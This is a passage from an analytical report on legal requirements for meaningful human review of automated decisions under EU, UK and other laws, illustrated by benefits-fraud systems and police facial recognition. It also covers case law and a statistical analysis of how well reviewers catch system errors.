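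The Commission presented this as a gain in legal certainty. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had designed its service around it. The objection is persuasive in Uber's case, because under the proposed text the company could have argued that its contracts with drivers depended on automatic deactivation. Having staff available to check each case would not have defeated that argument. Uber would still have owed drivers information and a human review on request.

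The member states have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes several GDPR amendments in that position but none to Article 22, which is consistent with the Council having dropped the change but does not confirm it.

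The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's data protection and privacy rules, according to *Ranking* by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start talks only when Parliament has a position. Article 22 applies as it stands until those talks finish.

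### Which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act, and this part is already law. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the basic scheme.

The Act identifies high-risk systems in two ways. One covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Medical devices are an example. The other is a list of uses in Annex III, which has eight areas:

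- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specified uses within each area count. In essential services, for example, these include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits, assessing their creditworthiness and prioritizing emergency calls.

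An AI system that flags benefit claims so that an office can reduce or stop payments probably falls within Annex III. So does the police camera, since it identifies people remotely by their faces. Article 14 does not apply directly to the braking car, because the AI Act leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle-safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

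Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished letter |
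| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review | Checking whether a teacher's grades depart from her usual pattern |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating or indexing the documents in a file |

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, reliability or behaviour. Such a system is always high-risk if it falls in an Annex III area. A tool that ranks benefit claimants by their likelihood of fraud is therefore high-risk, however carefully an official reads the file afterwards, though a tool that finds duplicate applications may qualify for the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

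It is still hard to distinguish preparing a decision from influencing it. A tool that summarises a claimant's file may look preparatory, but it can determine the outcome if it leaves out the letter explaining an income gap. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it missed that date.

One clear advantage of Annex III over Article 22 is that a system may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review points out for employment. This matters because the human may still follow the system, as officers making custody decisions frequently did with Durham's risk tool.

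### What Article 14 lets the overseer do

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system for human oversight. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists in paragraph 4 what the system must enable its overseers to do. The examples below apply the list to an AI system that flags benefit claims.

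| What overseers must be able to do | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that it handles seasonal income badly, and notice a sudden rise in flags |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a red flag may make a weak case look strong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80" means an 80% chance of fraud or only a place in a ranking |
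| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep paying a claimant despite the flag |
| Intervene in its operation or halt it safely | Stop the flagging without leaving half-finished suspensions in the payment system |

The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not offer every ability in the same form for every system. It also covers only what overseers are able to do, so a system with a clear override button and good explanations can meet Article 14's design requirements even if nobody in the office using it presses the button.

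The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because an overseer can know about the tendency and still give in to it. The abilities to interpret and to override are easier to test, because an inspector can ask a reviewer what a score means or watch her try to reverse it.

When a system performs remote biometric identification, the deployer also may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule covers systems that search for one face among many, such as a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist, but not systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller with her passport photo.

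In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person check does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The practical reason is that an officer, like the one in the shopping street, may lose sight of a suspect while a colleague compares the photographs. But a mistaken match can lead to a stop, an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the check in some of the settings where an error does the most harm. A second officer at a control desk could often check the match while the first follows the person. The other requirements of Article 14 still apply.

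### What the deployer must do, and when

Article 26 requires the benefits office, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Naming a supervisor is not enough to meet this requirement. If she has no authority to restore a payment, the office has either chosen the wrong person or given her too little power.

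The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

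A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. When police use a system to search recorded footage for a face, Article 26 forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. Public bodies and some private deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first use.

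None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a person in the EU who wants a human decision must rely mainly on Article 22, its equivalent for the police, and national law. Those rules give little help against a poorly designed system if an official takes a real part in the decision.

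### What makes intervention meaningful

The quality of human involvement matters under both EU laws. Under the GDPR, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human review is meaningless. Under the AI Act, a deployer breaches Article 26 if the person overseeing the system lacks competence or authority.

The AP, the authority that later fined Uber, consulted the public on the subject in March 2025 and issued guidance that July. In its draft, the AP argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land. The guidance is for organisations that want their human intervention to be meaningful, and it groups the conditions for this under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

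The conditions on reviewers concern what they know and are free to do. An official checking a fraud flag needs to understand what the software can and cannot detect, and be able to weigh facts it never received, such as a claimant's explanation on the phone. She also needs to be able to disagree without harming her own position, because she has no real authority if her organisation formally permits overrides but reprimands people for making them.

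Design also affects this judgement. A screen that shows the two conflicting income figures and their dates gives the official something to check, which a red flag alone does not. The process determines when the review happens and how much time she has. Governance covers who is responsible for the arrangement and whether anyone tests that it works.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined the quality of human review in another Uber case in April 2023, which involved drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. The National Law Review advises businesses to document the decision-making process and any human review.

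A reviewer's frequent agreement with the software proves little by itself. If a system is right in 98 cases out of 100, both careful and careless reviewers will approve nearly all its outputs. The difference shows in their working conditions and in how they handle the two cases the system gets wrong.

### How other laws draw the line

Outside the GDPR and the AI Act, laws differ mainly over whether a person must take part before the decision or only when someone objects.

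The UK has moved towards human review after a decision is made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that EU authorities had to develop through guidance. The Act also allows many more such decisions. Mills & Reeve explain that an organisation can now rely on its legitimate interests, which are not a valid legal basis under Article 22, but must provide information, a way to contest the decision and human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. In the firm's view, the change does not mean that Uber's process would have been lawful in the UK.

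Italy has moved in the opposite direction for employees. Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 took effect on 23 October, according to The Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026). Its Article 41 requires "effective and independent human decision-making" when an employer uses AI in final decisions on hiring, changes to employment, dismissal, discipline or performance. Employees cannot waive this requirement, even by consent, although consent is one of the exceptions in Article 22. A dismissal that breaks the rule is void, which is a more direct remedy for the worker than a fine paid to the state.

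The decree leaves out recruitment and candidate selection, even when software rejects an applicant. Article 22 still applies if no person takes a real part in the rejection, and the AI Act's duties will cover many recruitment systems from December 2027.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A questionnaire places each system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, while a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. This approach depends on each department scoring its own system honestly.

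In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight of high-impact AI, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the minimum practices, which officials can waive. The memorandum is executive policy, so a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress.

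California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If no one meets these conditions, consumers generally have a right to opt out, though a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

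Colorado's AI law of 2024 was broader, because it covered any AI system that was a substantial factor in an important decision. It let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and pressure to rewrite it continued. The 2024 text therefore shows Colorado's original approach, but may not reflect what a business there must do now.

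| Law | Does it reach decision support? | When must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the human part is not meaningful, or under SCHUFA | Before the decision, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Oversight during use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Only if the human part is not meaningful | Usually on request, afterwards |
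| Italy's Decree 179 | Yes, for the employment decisions it covers | Before the decision takes effect |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Before the final decision at the two higher impact levels |
| US federal memorandum | Yes, if the output is a principal basis | As the agency judges suitable, with appeals where appropriate |
| California's regulations | Only if the human part falls short of the regulations' test | Through an opt-out or an appeal, from January 2027 |
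| Colorado's law of 2024, as passed | Yes, if the system is a substantial factor | On appeal, where technically feasible |

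## The tests a decision must pass under human rights and privacy law

A decision can satisfy every rule on human involvement and still be unlawful. The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from many public bodies and used a risk model to flag people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. Inspectorate staff examined the results before passing on any names, and officials had to investigate before anyone lost a payment. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because the system intruded disproportionately on private life and nobody outside the government could check how it worked.

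The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under Article 8, an interference must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". EU judges usually divide this last requirement into suitability, necessity and balance, while the European Court of Human Rights tends to consider them together. Other rules forbid discrimination and give people a right to reasons for a decision and to an effective remedy. An authority must pass every test, but most of them concern the system or the policy for using it, which a reviewer handling a single case cannot change.

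### Legal basis and legitimate aim

A legal basis must be public and precise enough for people to foresee when officials may act against them, and it must prevent officials from acting arbitrarily. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had failed this test. The force used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. The court found that the force's policies gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone the police wanted intelligence about.

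The court accepted that published police policies could in principle supply the legal basis without an Act of Parliament, so a force that fails this test can try again with a better policy.

Authorities nearly always pass the test of a legitimate aim. The Hague court accepted that the Dutch state had good reason to fight fraud, and judges rarely doubt that police want to prevent crime. The aim matters mainly because courts use it to judge whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, which is easier when the aim is specific. Almost any camera could be justified by "public safety", but if the stated aim is to find people wanted for robbery, a judge can ask how many of them the camera has found.

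### Suitability and the five in six

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. Whether it does can depend on a human check, as in the EU's scheme for passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send these records to police units, which automatically compare them with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the scheme, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in June 2022 (C-817/19).

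The Court noted that at least five out of six people the automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. It still accepted the scheme as suitable, but said its suitability essentially depended on how well people verified the matches afterwards. Staff must therefore review each match individually, without relying on automation, before passing it to the authorities that might act on it. Governments must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the units must document the reviews. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes precedence.

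Corrêa and colleagues cite this judgment, together with SCHUFA, as linking human intervention to fairness. It does, but the Court also made the scheme's validity depend on other limits. Police could use the data only against terrorism and serious crime connected with air travel. Governments could cover every flight within the EU only if they faced a real terrorist threat. After six months, they could keep data only on passengers for whom there was objective evidence of a risk. Even error-free human review could not have satisfied these limits.

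The Court also set no figure for how many false matches reviewers must catch, so a country could follow all its rules on procedure and still have a check that works badly.

### Necessity and balance

A measure is necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. A necessary measure must also be balanced, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to the right.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the metro about a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his protest. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had probably used facial recognition to identify him and live facial recognition to find him. It held that Russia had violated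 his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but decided the case on whether the measures were necessary in a democratic society. They required a strong justification for facial recognition, and the strongest for live facial recognition. Glukhin had protested peacefully, endangered nobody and committed a minor offence at most. The software had identified him correctly, officers had arrested him and a judge had convicted him, so neither greater accuracy nor more human involvement would have made the process lawful.

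The court's reasoning concerned how minor Glukhin's offence was, which is closer to a question of balance than of necessity. It did not compare facial recognition with other ways of finding him. A court that tests necessity and balance separately might have reached the same result one step later, at the balance test.

The main issue in the SyRI case was the balance. The law allowed the government to combine 17 categories of data, including data on work, debts, housing and education, and the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. It argued that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew what the system looked for. That is a fair concern with fraud detection, but the secrecy left the judges unable to verify that the intrusion was justified. An authority that keeps its system secret can fail the balance test because it cannot prove its case. The Blavatnik School of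 Government's *The Netherlands* (2026), a survey of AI in Dutch criminal justice, gives both transparency and proportionality as reasons for the ruling.

### Discrimination

South Wales Police also lost on equality. British public authorities have a duty to consider how their policies may affect different groups, such as people of different races and sexes. The force had never checked whether its software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. It pointed out that an officer always looked at a match before anyone approached the person. The Court of Appeal did not accept this as a substitute, because officers also misidentify people and because the duty required the force to investigate the software itself. The force lost because it had not done so, and the court did not find that the software was biased.

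In a more recent Dutch case, probation officers used OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year to help them advise courts and prosecutors. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that a person was always involved when it was used. The probation service suspended the tool in February 2026, after research by the justice inspectorate suggested that it could misjudge the risk and might discriminate. It is unclear how many flawed assessments probation officers relied on, or how many of these assessments judges then took into account. An individual officer would have struggled to notice a pattern of misjudgment or discrimination in her own cases.

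### Reasons, explanations and an effective remedy

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how much people may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed them.

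The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complicated formula or describing every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a benefits office that used automated fraud flags could tell a claimant that she would not have been flagged if her declared income for March had matched her tax record.

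She can see from that explanation which figure to dispute, but not whether a mismatch in one month deserves so much weight. A score based on dozens of factors may also have many explanations of this sort, and some may make the company look better than others.

The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had cited to withhold the weights in its scores. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. The Dutch state could have used a similar arrangement for SyRI, letting judges examine the risk model without revealing it to fraudsters.

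The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions, so a claimant may not get one if an official took a real part in deciding her case. Article 86 of the AI Act addresses that gap for most Annex III systems by entitling people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

Besides an explanation, an effective remedy requires that the person know about the decision and be able to challenge it before a court or another body with the power to correct it. SyRI also fell short here, because the government did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them. In the passenger data case, the Court of Justice barred self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had picked someone out, and the passenger then could not contest the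 match effectively.

### What the data protection principles add

The GDPR sets principles for every use of personal data, whether or not a person makes the decision. Similar principles bind the police. Three of these principles matter most for decisions.

| Principle | What it requires | How a benefits office could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for a stated purpose and do not reuse them for an incompatible one | It searches health records, collected for treatment, for signs of fraud |
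| Minimisation | Use only the data the purpose needs | It adds a claimant's school record to a check on this year's income |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and correct or erase wrong data | It treats a job that ended in May as current income in July |

A reviewer can help most with accuracy. An official who phones a claimant may learn within minutes that the claimant's job has ended. She is less likely to notice that the office had no right to use a health record, because the record looks the same whether or not its use is lawful. The Hague court found that the SyRI legislation did too little to ensure purpose limitation and data minimisation, and reviewing individual files more carefully would not have corrected that.

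Accuracy also requires the office to record a prediction as a prediction, not as a fact. Dutch courts have refused to treat a facial recognition hit as sufficient evidence by itself, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. In November 2026, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reported that the British police inspectorate had found that some officers treated scores from searches of stored images as entirely accurate and did not check further.

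### Live facial recognition in London

In February 2024, police told Shaun Thompson he was a wanted man as he was leaving London Bridge station after a shift with a charity that works to prevent knife crime. A camera had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Ball reports that Thompson was the victim of the assault that police suspected his brother of committing. Thompson recalled that when he asked what he was wanted for, the officers replied, "that's what we're here to find out". They tried to take his fingerprints and let him go after 30 minutes.

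Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a claim against the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. The force adopted a new policy in September 2024. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the policy removed broad watchlist categories that had covered victims, associates of people on the list and people at risk of harm.

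The High Court upheld the new policy in April 2026. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the force may use the cameras in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate. The judges held that these rules limited officers' discretion in ways that the South Wales policies had not.

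The ruling settles less than the force's supporters suggest, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate and the court therefore decided only whether its rules were clear enough. Page points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that nobody tested whether the cameras were necessary, and that the court declined to consider permanent cameras because it considered the question speculative. The force planned to install cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Thompson has said he will appeal.

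#### How many alerts are right

Whether the cameras are suitable depends partly on what share of their alerts are correct, which is easy to misjudge. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
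| No alert | 1 | about 99,890 | about 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only about one alert in twelve is right, although the system classifies 99.9% of passers-by correctly. People who are not on the list outnumber those who are by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. An officer who has heard that the system is "99.9% accurate" may be almost certain of a match that is probably wrong.

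The police figures are much better than those in this example. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, or about one for every 300,000 faces. If the camera in the example had the same rate, roughly 27 in 28 of its alerts would be right.

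However, a low rate of false alerts per face scanned does not guarantee that most alerts are right. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations over six months and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Its false alert rate per face was still lower than the Metropolitan Police's. Neither force's rate counts the wanted people whom the cameras missed.

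#### Are the cameras suitable and necessary?

The rail trial cost more than £320,000 and its alerts led to no arrests, so it is hard to call those deployments suitable for catching wanted people. The results are stronger in Croydon, south London, where police tested fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media reports 173 arrests from over 470,000 people who passed the cameras. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

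Necessity depends heavily on the watchlist. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, Ben Russell, the national police lead for facial recognition, said that for a football match between a London team and a Manchester team, he would include people wanted in both cities but not people wanted in Devon and Cornwall. Including them, he said, would be disproportionate and unlikely to produce results.

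Figures from Manchester suggest that a longer watchlist does not always lead to more arrests. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) covers five deployments in the city centre between 21 November and 29 December 2025. On two of those days the list had fewer than 3,000 entries, and there were 7 alerts and 4 arrests from 32,759 faces. On the other three it had between 8,684 and 9,290 entries, and there were 40 alerts and 10 arrests from 96,984 faces. Alerts per face were almost twice as high with the longer lists, but arrests per face were no higher. Five days in one city prove little, and some alerts are useful even without an arrest. But a force needs this kind of comparison to show that each category on its list is necessary.

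#### Weighing the arrests against the scans

The balance is harder to settle. Biometric Update reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year, with more than 1,100 arrests, or roughly one arrest for every 3,800 faces. The force immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not trigger an alert, so the intrusion on each of them is brief.

In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one person does not carry more weight because many others experience it too. On that approach, the police could scan an entire city and the number of faces would hardly affect the balance. This seems too generous to the police, because part of the harm is the change in people's behaviour, which grows as cameras spread. Carlo says she has avoided protests where the police use them. *Glukhin* also requires the strongest justification for live facial recognition,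 although its facts were more extreme because the police were pursuing a peaceful protester.

A correct alert also burdens the person it identifies. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office. Police may have had good reason to check on the other 79, but the figures do not indicate that those checks uncovered a breach. All 86 stops count as successes in a false alert rate.

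#### Eight out of ten

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about once in 18 times. If only a fifth were black, this would happen about once in 13,000 times. The force needs a good estimate of that share before it can dismiss the result. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on the list if it contains many people of similar appearance.

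No court has ruled on this evidence. Page notes that the claimants in Thompson's case "no more than faintly asserted" their argument about race, and they did not rely on the equality duty, which was the basis for part of the ruling in *Bridges*.

#### Reasons, remedies and the next law

Thompson's stop also shows how little officers on the street can sometimes explain. They knew that the system had flagged him but not whether he was the man they wanted. He eventually obtained a remedy when the force paid him a settlement. People whom the cameras only scan may see a warning sign, but they have no individual decision to appeal, so their main option is to challenge the policy.

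The British government has promised a statute on police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes a law that would set out specific powers and duties and create an independent oversight body. In extreme cases, that body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people could be in the area. That condition would rule out very little in central London, so protection there would have to come from the separate requirement of proportionality.

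The details of that requirement are missing. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like. The new rules are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament. For now, British police rely on general law and their own policies.

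The government also wants to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Because this is a different aim, evidence that the cameras catch violent offenders would not justify it. The government would have to show separately that scanning a crowd is a necessary and proportionate way to find someone suspected only of breaching immigration rules.

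EU law is much stricter. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise it beforehand. These exceptions would not cover London's practice of searching for people wanted on many kinds of warrant. EU lawmakers have therefore settled part of the balance in advance, which leaves the officer at the camera with less to decide. The rules will also require two people to check matches.

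### What ethical codes add

Ethical codes can cover countries and uses that the law does not reach. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 states adopted in 2021, begins with the choice of whether to use AI at all. It recommends that the chosen method be proportionate to a legitimate aim, suit the context and be based on rigorous science. People should make the final decision when it is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. As a rule, nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring.

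These rules are clearest for a planned decision to kill someone or withdraw treatment, when a person has time to think. They are much less clear for a car that brakes by itself. Its software makes a choice that may kill someone, but a ban on automatic braking would lead to more deaths. A system that ranks emergency calls is also a difficult case, because a patient it ranks too low may die while waiting, even though the system does not decide that the patient will die. UNESCO's phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions but does not identify them.

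UNESCO's ban on mass surveillance has a similar problem. Big Brother Watch calls the London cameras mass surveillance, while the police regard them as a targeted search for people on a list. UNESCO does not settle the dispute because it doesn't specify what number of faces, storage period or type of watchlist would make a system mass surveillance.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The principles call for human oversight "in a manner appropriate to the context", and for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. They also call for ways, where appropriate, to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks undue harm. A benefits office could apply these principles when it buys software, for example by refusing a product that staff cannot switch off. However, the principles do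 not specify whether a 5% risk of a wrongful suspension is "undue", or whether an official must see each flag before a payment stops.

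## How well people catch an AI system's errors

Requiring an official to review every flag before stopping a payment protects claimants only if the official can tell wrong flags from right ones. Walter (2023) points out in *Human Oversight Done Right* that a reviewer can fail in two ways, by leaving a wrong output in place or by overturning a right one. People who call for human review usually have the first mistake in mind, but the second can cancel out all the benefit of the review.

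Suppose software flags 1,000 benefit claims as overpaid, and 5% of the flags are wrong. An official reviews them all, overturning 60% of the wrong flags and 4% of the correct ones. She corrects 30 of the 50 wrong flags and misses 20, but she also overturns 38 of the 950 correct flags. After her review, 58 claims have the wrong decision instead of 50, so accuracy has fallen from 95% to 94.2%.

As in the watchlist example, the reviewer's low error rate applies to the right flags, which outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to 1. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right outputs she overturns, her review changes accuracy by *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*. Here the change is 0.030 − 0.038, so her review lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. It would leave accuracy unchanged if the software were wrong in 6.25% of cases.

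The same official would be very useful with less accurate software. In the EU's passenger data scheme, at least five out of six automated matches were false. If she checked those matches with the same skill, she would raise the share of correct decisions from about 17% to 66%. If an agency buys more accurate software but leaves its review procedure unchanged, its reviewers may therefore start to introduce more errors than they correct.

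### Ability to judge and readiness to override

Psychologists analyse this kind of task with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily she acts on a suspicion. Each of the AI system's flags leaves the official with some doubt. Wrong flags raise more doubt on average, but some right flags look odd and some wrong ones look convincing. The more different right and wrong flags look to her, the better she can tell them apart. She overrides a flag when her doubt passes a threshold, and a lower threshold makes her readier to override.

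The usual measure of a person's ability to tell wrong flags from right ones is *d′* ("d-prime"), which equals *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*). Here *h* is the share of wrong flags the person overrides, *f* is the share of right flags they override, and *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For an official who overrides 60% of wrong flags and 4% of right ones, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.04) is −1.75, so *d′* is 2.0. Someone who overrode flags at random would score 0, because they would override right and wrong flags equally often.

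If the official's ability stays at 2.0 and only her threshold changes, the results vary a great deal. The last column of the table counts a needless override as one unit of harm and a missed error as ten.

| | Wrong flags caught (of 50) | Right flags overturned (of 950) | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 95% | 500 |
| Reluctant to override | 19 | 10 | 95.9% | 320 |
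| The official in the example | 30 | 38 | 94.2% | 238 |
| Ready to override | 40 | 116 | 87.4% | 216 |

A reviewer who rarely overrides the system is the most accurate, and one who often overrides it is the least accurate. The ranking changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. In the benefits office, a needless override means somebody keeps money she is not entitled to, which the office can try to recover. A missed error means somebody loses a payment she is owed, and perhaps her home. If that is ten times as bad, the reviewer who often overrides does the least harm, despite making the most mistakes.

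The official in the original example corrects 30 errors and adds 38, so her review is worth having, leaving aside her salary, if a missed error does more than about 1.27 times (38/30) as much harm as a needless override. In other settings, a needless override can do more harm than a missed error. If a dispatcher wrongly downgrades an emergency call that the software correctly marked as urgent, someone may die, so a reviewer who is reluctant to override the software is safer there.

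How bad it is to accept a wrong decision from an AI system, compared with overriding a correct one, is a value judgement. If an agency does not make that judgement, each reviewer sets their own threshold for overriding the system. The agency also cannot infer from a rise in overrides that its reviewers have become better at catching errors, because a lower threshold alone would produce the same rise.

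### Automation bias in reading scans

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice. A reviewer with automation bias may act on a wrong alert or miss something because the system raised no alert.

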